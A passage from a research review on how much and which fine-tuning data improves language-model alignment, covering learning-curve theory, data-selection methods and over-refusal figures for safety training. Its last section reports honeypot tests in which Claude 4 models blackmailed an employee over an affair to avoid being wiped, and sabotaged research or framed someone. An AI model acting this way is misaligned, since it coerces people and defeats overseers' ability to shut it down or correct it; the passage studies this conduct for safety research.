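Real lessons are unlikely to be equally common. Most instruction data shows how to lay out a helpful answer, while very little of it may show how to handle a request from someone who is being blackmailed. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked out what happens when a learner that simply memorises meets lessons of unequal frequency. Its expected error after n examples is

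$$E_n = \sum_i \theta_i (1 - \theta_i)^n$$

where θᵢ is the probability that an example or a test question involves lesson i. Each term multiplies the chance that the test calls for a lesson by the chance that none of the n examples taught it. If m lessons are equally common, the error shrinks roughly as e^(−n/m), which gives the plateau again. If the i-th most common lesson has a probability proportional to i^(−(α+1)), a pattern known as a Zipf distribution, the error shrinks as a power law:

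$$E_n \propto n^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$$

A small α means a long tail of rare lessons. With α = 0.1, Hutter's approximation gives an error of about 63% after 1,000 examples, 51% after 10,000 and 41% after 100,000. Each tenfold increase removes about a fifth of the remaining errors, however large the dataset already is. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives the same difference between equal and Zipf-distributed frequencies.

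This supports the idea of slow, continuing improvement, but not the exact formula fitted to the Llama scores. Hutter's power law describes an error that falls towards zero, so the corresponding score approaches 100% but never exceeds it.

A finite dataset also runs out of rare lessons eventually. Hutter tested the theory on about 20,000 words from a book, more than half of which appeared only once. The error roughly followed a power law at moderate sizes but fell faster at larger sizes, as it does when the set of lessons is limited. The same data can produce a slow rise over one range and a plateau further on, so two research teams with different findings could each be right about the range they tested.

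If lessons fall into a few groups with very different frequencies, the curve can also slow sharply once the model has learned the most common group, then keep rising as it learns the rest. That would fit the finding that formatting errors level off within about 100 examples while reasoning errors keep falling. A flat stretch can even come before most of the improvement. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studied artificial data built from nested rules and found an S-shaped curve, because a network learns little until it has seen enough examples to detect the lowest-level rules.

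Hutter calls the memorising learner "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning. A language model generalises, so it may learn many lessons from one example or need many examples to learn one lesson. Results from simpler machine learning don't settle the question either. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reviews one study in which an exponential fitted best in 64 of 86 cases and a power law in 13, and another in which a power law fitted best on 12 of 14 datasets.

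### A flat curve in Xwin-LM

In *Xwin-LM*, Ni, Hu and colleagues (2024) report one of the flattest curves for SFT. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on conversations between users and OpenAI's models, and counted data in turns. They tested the results on the original AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 questions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Gains slowed beyond 8,000 turns when the training responses came from GPT-4. With GPT-3.5 Turbo responses, going from 38,000 to 154,000 turns raised the win rate by only 0.45 points.

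Sampling error on 805 questions ranges from 1.3 points at a win rate of 83% to 1.8 points at 50%, so the true gain could be zero or a couple of points. It was probably smaller than the gain on even the flat Dolly curve, where four times the data would raise a score by nearly 7%, for example from a win rate of 70% to almost 75%.

The curve may look flat partly because of the test. AlpacaEval win rates can't exceed 100%, and the opponent, text-davinci-003, was weak even at the time, so a large difference in quality can look small near the top. After all stages of training, the 7-billion-parameter Xwin model won 90.4% of comparisons, one percentage point less than Claude 2, but it scored 6.63 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.06 for Claude 2. Misbehaviour rates have the same problem near zero, since a model that misbehaves in 1% of tests can improve by only one percentage point.

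The use of GPT-4 as the judge may also have flattened the curve. Ni and colleagues found that training on 16,000 turns with GPT-4 responses scored 9.63 points higher than training on 19,000 turns with GPT-3.5 Turbo responses. They suggest that quality matters more than quantity, or that GPT-4 gives higher scores to models trained on its own outputs. If the scores mostly reflect writing style, they will stop rising once the model has learned that style, even if it is still learning other things.

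Still, the test had room for higher scores. The team sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the 70-billion-parameter model and picked the best with a reward model. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on those raised its win rate from 83.0% to 88.2%, and DPO raised it to 90.4%. The 70-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 92.5% to 96.9%. The plateau therefore seems specific to imitating more chat responses of the same quality, and it doesn't show that the models had nothing more to gain from alignment fine-tuning.

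### Effects of the training design

Training a separate model for each dataset size is expensive, so some researchers train once on all the data and score checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved along the way. The KTO win rates come from checkpoints. A checkpoint from a quarter of the way through a run differs from a model that has completed its training on a quarter of the data, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which tends to help. O'Neill and colleagues found that, at their recommended learning rate, lowering the rate gradually gave a better validation loss than keeping it constant in all six settings they compared.

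A checkpoint from the middle of the run misses much of that benefit, so it can make a small dataset look worse than it is and exaggerate the later gains. Near the end, though, the learning rate may be so low that the model barely changes, and the curve will flatten whatever the remaining examples contain. It is therefore hard to tell which way checkpoints distort a curve without knowing the learning-rate schedule. OpenAssistant's drop from 15.2% to 10.4% is about ten times the margin of error that Khera and colleagues give, so chance differences between seeds probably didn't cause it, though something about that stage of training may have.

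Similar details have misled researchers before. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) recounts how two teams studying pretraining disagreed about how fast datasets should grow with model size. Later work attributed much of the disagreement to how the teams counted parameters and to their learning-rate schedules and other training settings.

Kopiczko and colleagues avoided the checkpoint problem by training every combination of dataset size and number of passes from the base model, with its own schedule. Their results show how much the curve depends on what stays constant as the data grows. These are average scores on three reasoning tests for Olmo 3 7B, trained on mathematical solutions from a stronger teacher:

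| Examples | Passes | Total updates | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16 | 6,400 | 26.1% |
| 1,600 | 16 | 25,600 | 35.5% |
| 6,400 | 4 | 25,600 | 24.1% |
| 25,600 | 1 | 25,600 | 13.3% |

When models made 16 passes over their training data, quadrupling the data raised accuracy by more than nine points. When the number of updates was fixed instead, adding data lowered accuracy by 22 points, partly because models that had seen each solution only once often failed to finish their answers. Two teams using the same model and pool of solutions could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether more data helps, depending on whether they fixed the number of passes or the number of updates. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* points out that calling a curve exponential or a power law means little without specifying what is on the horizontal axis.

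Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, trained a model to predict news text using datasets of different sizes. With the number of updates fixed, the largest datasets brought no consistent improvement. With 150 passes over every dataset, accuracy kept rising as data was added, but about 30% of the data was enough to reach 90% of the accuracy achieved with all of it. They think the gains faded partly because models trained on the larger datasets hadn't finished learning. The model had only 2.4 million trainable parameters and learned general text, so the percentages shouldn't be carried over to alignment fine-tuning.

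A single run per dataset size can mislead, because the result depends partly on which examples are drawn. In the same study, Wiegand and colleagues drew five random subsets at each of several sizes and trained on each for one pass. With 2,048 text sequences, accuracy averaged 5.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Doubling the data added about 1.4 points, so one unlucky draw could have hidden the gain. With 65,536 sequences, the standard deviation was 0.2 points. Chance matters most for small datasets, which is where researchers look for evidence that a thousand examples are enough. Repeating a run on the same examples with a new seed doesn't measure the variation from the choice of examples.

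### Several curves through the same points

Even accurate scores may not reveal the shape. As an illustration, fitting a power law to the five UltraFeedback win rates after training began gives roughly 11.6 × x^0.19, where x is again the percentage of the dataset. Extending it and the published plateau curve beyond the data gives:

| | Published plateau curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Typical miss on the five observed win rates | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
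| Win rate with twice the data | 27.5% | 32% |
| Win rate with four times the data | 27.5% | 37% |
| Win rate with ten times the data | 27.5% | 44% |

A plateau curve with slightly different constants would miss by about one point, but with only five win rates, all from checkpoints, that is a weak reason to prefer it. The two curves fit the existing results equally well, but only the one that keeps rising implies that collecting more data would help.

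This ambiguity remains even when researchers agree on the type of formula. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied power laws that predict pretraining loss. On artificial data, they found two versions of the same formula that were both within 1% of the best possible fit, but whose estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75. Those estimates extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run in the data. On four real sets of results, versions that fitted at least as well as the standard method's gave estimates that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Most fine-tuning studies have far fewer data points and noisier scores.

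Studies of reinforcement learning have also found that different curves can fit the same scores. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted one curve that rises steadily with the logarithm of computation and another that levels off towards a ceiling. Both matched the scores used for fitting. Only later scores distinguished them, and which curve predicted those scores better varied between training runs and benchmarks. In *EdgeBench* (2026), which measures how AI systems learn from experience in an environment, several S-shaped curves fitted almost equally well, so the researchers chose the one with the most plausible mechanism.

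A fitted curve that assumes steady growth can miss a real ceiling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted a power law with an adjustable ceiling to results from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU hours. The fit put the ceiling at a perfect score of 1.0, although performance levelled off near 0.65. Leaving out the results below 5,000 hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. An S-shaped curve put the ceiling at about 0.645 and was much less sensitive to the choice of range. These runs varied compute rather than the number of examples, but fitting a formula to the early part of a data curve carries the same risk.

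The wide use of power laws is weak evidence that they are the right fit. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 used a power law to quantify their trend. Most of the papers that reported their number of data points had fewer than 50, and only 28 papers described how they fitted the curve.

*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) models validation loss as a power law plus a constant, which is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Loss on such a curve falls quickly at first, then slowly approaches the constant. The paper presents this as consistent with both the LIMA result and the evidence that larger datasets keep helping. That is reasonable for loss, but it doesn't establish how much further the loss can fall, or whether the remaining improvement would change how the model behaves.

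### An experiment that could tell them apart

*Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes the formula that best fits the observed points from the one that best predicts the next. A developer needs the second, and can find it by holding back the largest datasets when fitting. A team could fit several formulas to results from 1,000 to 50,000 examples, record each one's predictions for 100,000 and 200,000, and only then train on those amounts.

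In the UltraFeedback illustration, doubling the data would separate the forecasts by about five points. That gap is roughly three times the sampling error on 800 prompts, but differences between runs could still make it hard to detect. Quadrupling the data would separate the forecasts by more than nine points.

The team would need to train separately at each dataset size, with a complete learning-rate schedule for each run and several random draws of examples from the same source. They would also need to try different numbers of passes at each size and use separate prompts to choose the best. Otherwise a large dataset might score worse because the model trained on it too little, or a small one because the model trained on it too long.

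Scoring the same models in several ways would show whether a plateau comes from the measure. If the win rate is flat against a weak opponent but still rising against a stronger one, the weak opponent is too easy to beat for the first test to show further improvement. If the win rate is flat against both but accuracy on questions with known answers is rising, the judge is probably missing an improvement in skill. Studying alignment would also require measuring harmful compliance, over-refusal and behaviour in long conversations, since a formula that predicts mathematics scores may not predict these.

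The team could also test the rare-lessons explanation by sorting the test prompts by how often similar situations appear in the training data. If rare lessons keep the curve rising, scores should level off early on common situations and keep improving on rare ones. Training on a second pool in which every kind of situation is equally common should then produce faster gains on situations that were rare in the first pool, and an earlier plateau overall.

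## Whether choosing data beats adding data

A large pool of fine-tuning data usually contains wrong answers, near-duplicates and examples of things the model can already do, so a developer might gain more by picking out the best examples than by collecting more. The LIMA researchers chose many of their examples by hand, but nobody can do that for a million examples, so researchers have looked for selection rules that a computer can apply.

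A selection rule is useful only if the examples it picks train a better model than the same number of random examples, such as 10,000 of each. Outperforming a model trained on the whole pool doesn't show that the rule works, since a random subset can sometimes do that too.

### How the methods score examples

The most direct way to choose data is to have a judge model grade every example. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to grade the examples in the Alpaca dataset for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 5, and kept those that scored at least 4.5.

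In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT gives most examples similar grades when it grades them one at a time. For their method, DEITA, they took 2,000 instructions and had ChatGPT rewrite each one five times, making it more complex each time. ChatGPT then scored all six versions side by side, which revealed small differences. Liu and colleagues trained a small LLaMA model to predict these scores so that it could grade a whole pool cheaply, and trained another in the same way to score response quality. DEITA goes through the examples from highest score to lowest and adds one only if it differs enough from those already chosen.

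A much cruder rule is to keep the examples with the longest responses. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested this rule in *Long Is More for Alignment*, as did Shen (2024) in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Shen starts from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuning mainly teaches style. If so, Shen argues, the best examples are those that show a helpful style most clearly, and helpful answers tend to be detailed.

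All these scores ignore what the developer wants the model to do. Targeted methods start from a few sample tasks and look for training examples that should help with them. The method in *LESS* (2024) estimates how training on an example would change the model's weights. If that change points the same way as one that would improve the model on a sample task, the example is probably useful. In symbols, the estimated influence of a training example x on a sample v is

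$$\text{Inf}(x, v) = \sum_i \eta_i \cos\big(\nabla \ell(v; \theta_i),\ \Gamma(x; \theta_i)\big)$$

where θᵢ is a version of the model saved during a short trial run, ηᵢ is the learning rate at that point, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the sample, and Γ is the weight update that the optimiser would make for x. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. As *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) explains, LESS saves effort by computing gradients only for a small set of added weights and then compressing them. Even so, this step took 48 hours on a single A100 processor in the original experiments.

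Representation-based data similarity (RDS) takes less compute than gradient-based methods because it compares the model's internal activations instead. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tuned a version they call RDS+.

### RDS+ on a toy pool

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that is good at sums and personal advice. The developer has one sample of each task and can train on four of the six examples in the table below.

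RDS+ runs each example through the model and collects the last layer's activation vector at each token. It averages these vectors, giving more weight to later tokens because their vectors can reflect more of the text. For an example of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. RDS+ does the same for the two samples, then computes the cosine similarity between each example and each sample. The numbers in the table are invented, and the last two columns show what other methods would use.

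| Example in the pool | Similarity to sample sum | Similarity to sample advice | Judge's grade | Response tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 0.90 | 0.20 | 5 | 60 |
| Finding a train's speed | 0.85 | 0.15 | 5 | 90 |
| Finding a bus's speed | 0.84 | 0.15 | 5 | 80 |
| Comforting a friend who lost a job | 0.10 | 0.60 | 4 | 250 |
| Asking a manager for time off | 0.15 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 120 |
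| Telling a story about a dragon | 0.05 | 0.30 | 3.5 | 600 |

RDS+ then goes through the samples in turn, adding the closest remaining example to each. It adds the example about the restaurant bill for the sample sum, then the one about the grieving friend for the sample advice. In the next round it adds the train and the request for time off, which fills the set with two sums and two pieces of advice.

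Taking turns matters because ranking the pool by average similarity would have picked all three sums, whose similarities run higher, and only one piece of advice. Ivison and colleagues found the same problem in real data, where similarities to grade-school mathematics were higher than those to open-ended chat. Averaging lowered the trained model's overall score from 50.9 to 47.9.

Selecting by the judge's grades would also include all three sums, two of which teach almost the same thing. Selecting by length would pick the dragon example first.

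### Early results from small pools

The first studies found large benefits:

| Rule | Pool | Kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's accuracy grade (Chen and colleagues) | 52,002 | 9,229 | People preferred it to the full set on 63 of 160 prompts, and the full set on 33 |
| Complexity (Liu and colleagues) | about 300,000 | 6,000 | 6.27 on MT-Bench, against 5.84 for random choice |
| Response quality (Liu and colleagues) | about 100,000 | 6,000 | 5.67 on MT-Bench, against 4.93 for random choice |
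| Longest responses (Zhao and colleagues) | 52,002 | 1,000 | GPT-4 preferred it to the full set on 72.4% of prompts, and the full set on 15.2% |

Chen and colleagues also trained models on 9,000 random Alpaca examples, and GPT-4 clearly preferred the models trained on examples selected by grade. Selecting by grade and selecting by length produce almost entirely different datasets. ChatGPT gave most of Alpaca's 1,000 longest examples a grade of 3.5, so Chen and colleagues' filter would have removed those. But when Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 longest examples, GPT-4 preferred the result to a model trained on the 1,000 top-graded examples by 67.7% to 15.8%. Many different subsets of Alpaca probably work better than the full dataset, and it is doubtful that either rule found the examples that really matter.

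The length results could reflect GPT-4's bias toward long answers. The model trained on the longest Alpaca examples wrote 225 tokens on average, against 100 for the one trained on the top-graded examples. The LIMA-trained model averaged 212 tokens, so it offers a fairer comparison. The model trained on the longest examples still beat it by 46.3% to 28.3% at 7 billion parameters, but lost by 36.2% to 44.3% at 13 billion.

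Shen checked 50 of GPT-4's verdicts in favour of a model trained on long responses. In 33 cases, both answers met the request about equally well and the winner had more useful detail. The winner was worse in only four. Training on the long examples also gave the best average score on seven benchmarks that mostly have fixed answers, 49.9% compared with 47.9% for random examples. So the length rule seems to capture something useful, at least in a dataset as terse as Alpaca, whose responses average about 50 tokens.

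Some of the DEITA gains may be noise. Liu and colleagues report two scores for training on 6,000 random examples from their weaker pool, 4.93 in one set of experiments and 4.34 in another. That gap is nearly as large as the biggest improvement from selection. Using Chen and colleagues' approach, they also had ChatGPT directly grade the accuracy of 50,000 examples from each pool. In both cases, training on the 6,000 best-graded examples gave worse results than training on random ones.

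### Selection from larger pools

Developers of open models choose from millions of examples, far more than these studies used. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested six methods on two larger pools: OpenHermes 2.5, with about a million examples from 16 sources, and 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. Each method chose 10,000 examples, and the researchers also made five random draws of 10,000. These are averages over tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following:

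| Base model and pool | Five random draws | Best method | Worst method | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, OpenHermes | 57.0–59.3 | 59.6 | 54.0 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | 51.6–54.0 | 53.5 | 47.6 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2 7B, WildChat | 58.5–59.6 | 60.5 | 53.8 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, WildChat | 52.8–54.4 | 54.6 | 51.2 | 54.6 |

Xia and colleagues found no data-selection method significantly better than random choice. Their test was weak because it pooled scores from very different benchmarks, and a 40-point gap between mathematics and instruction-following scores can easily hide a two-point gain from better selection.

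Six selection methods in four settings give 24 results. If the methods were no better or worse than random choice, each result would have a one-in-six chance of beating all five random draws and the same chance of falling below all five, so about four of the 24 results should fall in each group. On these pools, five results beat all five draws and ten fell below all five, so selection helped about as often as chance would predict and hurt much more often.

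Several methods failed for identifiable reasons. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) selects examples whose instruction does little to help the model predict the response, and on OpenHermes it picked very short instructions, averaging 42 tokens. LESS needs samples of a target task. Xia and colleagues wanted a general assistant, so they gave it 1,000 random examples from the pool instead, which removes most of the method's advantage.

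Ivison and colleagues gave the targeted methods real targets, taking between 8 and 500 samples from each of seven benchmarks. They started with all the data that the developers of Tülu 2, an open assistant, had drawn on, and chose 10,000 examples separately for each benchmark. These are average scores for Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Choosing from 200,000 | Choosing from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
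| Text that most surprises the base model | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| LESS | 44.2 | too costly to run |
| Similarity in a small embedding model | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

LESS did beat random choice once it had a proper target. The difference between the columns also shows why a method can look good on a small pool and then fail on a large one. Picking 10,000 examples from 200,000 means taking the top 5%, but from 5.8 million it means taking the top 0.2%. If a score slightly overrates odd examples, the larger pool supplies many more extremely odd ones. This resembles over-optimisation against a reward model, except that the developer does the optimising by selecting data.

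Broad tests are needed to catch such failures. Ivison and colleagues used each method to build one set of 326,000 examples for all seven benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, a chat test, IFD scored 57.4, well above the 43.2 for balanced random selection. On SQuAD, a reading test, IFD scored 17.0, while balanced random selection scored 87.9. IFD had drawn heavily on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, which suits a chat test but evidently not one that needs short, exact answers.

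RDS+ averaged 50.9 on this task, compared with 47.5 for balanced random choice and 49.5 for the mixture Tülu 2's developers assembled. The random baselines are averages of three runs and the others are single runs, but RDS+'s lead of more than three points over random choice across seven tests is probably real.

RDS+'s lead depends on knowing the target tasks. RDS+ still averaged 50.4 when it selected data using samples from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, instead of samples from the seven benchmarks. But when Ivison and colleagues repeated this with Llama 3.1 8B and the newer Tülu 3 data, the Arena-Hard version averaged 67.3, far below the 74.7 from balanced random selection. Selecting for similarity to Arena-Hard gave this version the best AlpacaEval score of any, but poor scores on reading and foreign-language questions.

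### Coverage or difficulty

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) found that choosing fine-tuning examples at random often worked better than choosing them by any of five measures of difficulty. These measures included how unlikely an example is according to the model and how much the model's confidence in the answer varies during training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on between 1% and 75% of three multiple-choice datasets about everyday reasoning, and in most cases performance had levelled off by half the data. Many selection rules are based on the idea that hard examples teach the most, which these results don't support.

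Pandia and colleagues suspected that difficult examples cluster in a few corners of a dataset. To check, they grouped similar examples and compared each group's share of the pool, P, with its share of the chosen subset, Q. Their measure of the mismatch is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j P_j \log \frac{P_j}{M_j} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j Q_j \log \frac{Q_j}{M_j}, \qquad M_j = \frac{P_j + Q_j}{2}$$

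For example, suppose a pool is 50% advice, 30% mathematics and 20% code. A large random subset will have nearly the same shares, so its divergence from the pool will be close to zero. If the hardest examples are 10% advice, 10% mathematics and 80% code, their divergence is about 0.20.

Random subsets matched the pool best in every setting. Across methods and subset sizes, a larger mismatch was associated with lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Subset size may explain part of this, since larger subsets tend both to match the pool better and to train better models. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established cause and effect.

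They then built a method that aims only for coverage. To choose 500 examples, it sorts the pool into 500 groups of similar examples and takes one at random from each. On the three narrow datasets this was about as good as random choice, as one would expect if random choice already covers them. They also tried it on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, which covers many subjects. Each cell gives OLMo 2 7B's score with random choice, then with the coverage method:

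| Share of the 50,000 used | Knowledge (MMLU) | Reasoning (BBH) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61.2 / 62.6 | 48.8 / 48.8 | 36.5 / 31.8 |
| 10% | 61.6 / 62.7 | 48.5 / 49.6 | 31.1 / 34.9 |
| 25% | 61.7 / 62.6 | 48.2 / 48.4 | 37.5 / 40.2 |
| 100% | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 |

The coverage method raised scores on the knowledge test by about a point, barely improved reasoning, and had uneven effects on coding. Taking one example from each group gives small groups more weight than they have in the pool. If some lessons are rare, this is an easy way to keep them in the subset.

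Xia and colleagues saw a similar effect when they applied quality-based selection within each group of similar examples instead of across the whole pool. The rule that had done worst on OpenHermes, which selects responses that are hard for the model to predict, improved by 3.2 points on Qwen2 and 4.9 on Llama 3. These gains only brought it into the range of the random draws.

Difficulty may still help once coverage is fixed. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, drew 36 sets of 20,000 examples from a pool of two million and varied two properties separately. Coverage was the number of cells that a set occupied on a map of the pool. Depth combined how much the loss on an example fell with fine-tuning and how many skills the example required. Coverage and depth together explained over 70% of the variation in validation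 loss, and higher values of either were associated with lower loss. However, Pandia and colleagues gained nothing by choosing the most surprising example from each group, and doing so made results worse when the sets were small. Wu and colleagues' measure of depth favors examples that the model can learn from, whereas a surprising example may just be wrong or badly written.

### Preference pairs and safety examples

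For preference pairs, researchers often select by the margin between the two responses. The explicit margin is the gap between the scores that a reward model gives them, and the implicit margin is the gap between the probabilities that the model being trained gives them, adjusted for length. A large explicit margin suggests a clear lesson, while a small implicit one suggests that the model hasn't learned it yet. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that the two rules conflict when both margins are large or both are small. They subtract one from the other:

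$$M = |r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)| - |\hat{r}(x, y_w) - \hat{r}(x, y_l)|$$

Here r is the reward model's score and r̂ is the trained model's implicit score. The absolute values guard against mistakes by the reward model. In one pair from their data, the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 points higher, while the language model's implicit score was 5.5 points higher for the right answer. Without absolute values, the pair would score 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7 and look extremely valuable. With them, it scores 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of 1.3.

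Huang and colleagues used this measure to pick 40% of about 60,000 pairs for each of two models. Training on the chosen pairs beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 on Arena-Hard. These are some of the clearest gains over random choice in these studies, though both tests rely on judge models. They also report that 30,000 selected pairs beat a full set of 60,000, but this is weaker evidence for selection because many of the 30,000 came from new prompts that a language model had written.

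Safety data again raises the problem of over-refusal. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find features that are more common in safety prompts than in general ones. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret, such as one for biological weapons. A selection algorithm then repeatedly picked the prompt that added the most new safety features per word. Without the adjustment for length, the algorithm favoured long jailbreaks, and the trained model handled plainly worded harmful requests less safely.

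With 1,200 prompts from one safety dataset, this rule led to fewer unsafe responses than random choice on all six tests. On one set of jailbreaks the rate was 10.0%, compared with 19.7%. Li and colleagues didn't report over-refusal for that comparison, but they did for their final dataset, which joins 1,200 selected safety prompts with 1,200 harmless prompts rewritten to look dangerous. All the models below started from the same version of Llama 3.1 8B:

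| Training data | Examples | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected safety prompts and harmless look-alikes | 2,400 | 95.6% | 72.3% |
| Selected safety prompts only | 2,400 | 97.9% | 43.5% |
| Random safety prompts from the same source | 2,400 | 97.7% | 48.0% |
| The whole of that source | about 19,000 | 98.0% | 50.8% |
| WildJailbreak, which also has harmless look-alikes | 262,000 | 89.3% | 71.5% |

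The selected safety prompts alone were no better than random ones here, and they caused slightly more over-refusal. Nearly all the improvement in the final dataset came from the look-alikes, which is consistent with what Gupta and colleagues found. Choosing better refusals from a pool can't add a kind of example the pool lacks. Filtering also doesn't always keep an unwanted trait out of a model.

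### When a subset beats the whole pool

Training on a chosen subset most clearly beats training on the whole pool when much of the pool is bad. Alpaca has many incorrect or irrelevant responses, and when Chen and colleagues loosened their filter to let in 39,000 examples, most of the benefit disappeared. But a model trained on all 9,229 examples that passed the strict filter beat models trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of them, so more data still helped within the filtered set. The discarded examples also had some value, since the 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.8% on MMLU with the filtered data and 40.9% with the full dataset.

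Small subsets have less of an advantage when the full pool is better. Shen found that training on the 1,000 longest responses from WizardLM, a more demanding dataset of 70,000 examples, gave worse results than training on the full set, and that it took 4,200 to do better. In Xia and colleagues' four settings, the whole pool did better than every random draw, and only one of the six selection methods ever matched it. The main exception was a separate rule that took the longest examples from each group. On WildChat, Llama 3 scored 55.5 with this rule and 54.6 with the whole pool, but Qwen2 did no better with the rule than with random selection.

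Often selection gets the same result with less compute. RDS+ matched training on all 5.8 million examples with only 326,000, scoring 50.9 against 50.8, and pulled ahead only when it selected more than a million. Compute falls by less than the amount of training data does, because the model has to process the whole pool before choosing. Ivison and colleagues estimate that processing an example for selection takes a third as much compute as training on it for two passes. Processing the pool therefore takes as much compute as training on 1.9 million examples, and the whole procedure takes about 40% of the compute needed to train on everything.

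With the same amount of computation, a developer could skip the scoring and train on about 2.3 million random examples. Ivison and colleagues found that, when total computation is equal, RDS+ starts to beat random choice at around 326,000 selected examples. For a set of 10,000, scoring would take up nearly all the computation. Developers can score with a smaller model, which takes less computation, and can reuse the results. Both would make selection more competitive with random choice.

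A subset can also match the full set's average score while doing worse on a particular skill. In Pandia and colleagues' Tülu 3 experiment, a well-chosen tenth of the data was enough for knowledge and reasoning, but even a quarter left coding almost six points below the full set. Developers who care about a skill that is still improving with more data should be wary of a subset that only matches the full set on average.

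Selection can increase the benefit of collecting more data. When RDS+ selected 10,000 training examples per task, choosing from a pool of 5.8 million instead of 200,000 raised its average score by four points, because the larger pool contained closer matches to the target. Random selection did not benefit from the larger pool.

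## Whether a small set changes behaviour beyond the tests

For grade-school mathematics, a small dataset may be good enough if training on it produces the same test scores as training on a large one, because users' problems resemble the test problems. Alignment is harder to check with tests, because developers want a model that won't blackmail anyone in any situation, but they can test only a few situations. Training may improve how the model acts in those few without changing how it acts elsewhere. Researchers therefore also test models on out-of-distribution cases, which are unlike the training examples.

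### Training on cases that resemble the test

Anthropic faced this problem with its Claude 4 models. In one test, the model handles email for a fictional organisation and learns from the messages that an employee, Kyle, is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. The model sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe. Two similar tests gave it a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Researchers call these tests honeypots because each tempts the model to misbehave.

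Kutasov and colleagues attribute the behaviour mainly to a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which was ordinary chat without tools. They think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes plenty of science fiction about AIs that behave badly. A sabotage test supports this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied mostly to the character called Claude.

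The researchers tried training on situations very similar to the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of new honeypots and respond to them, then used a judge model to discard every transcript in which the assistant misbehaved. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens. This reduced the average rate of misaligned behaviour on the three tests only from 22% to 15%.

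Next, the researchers kept the situations and changed the responses. When Claude wrote a response, the system prompt contained an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They deleted this instruction before training so that Sonnet 4 learned from the response alone.

The assistant in these transcripts declined to misbehave with or without the instruction, but it gave different reasons. In one transcript written without the instruction, it discussed a damaged propeller and a rival system's safety record at length, and said only briefly that it would not sabotage the rival. In one written with the instruction, it thought about its duty to be transparent and planned to object to an unfair rule through proper channels. Training on the best version of these responses cut the misalignment rate to about 3%. The researchers saw similar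 results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so differences in dataset size don't explain the improvement.

Improving the responses while keeping the dataset roughly the same size had cut the rate by twelve percentage points. Nearly tripling the amount of this better data then cut it from about 3% to about 1%, and the researchers expect that a still larger set would lower it more.

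But training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment on a broader automated audit that the researchers had kept separate. The same pattern appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on these honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training data, though, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Anyone who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved, because training on near-copies of a test makes that test less useful as a warning of wider problems.

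### Advice about other people's dilemmas

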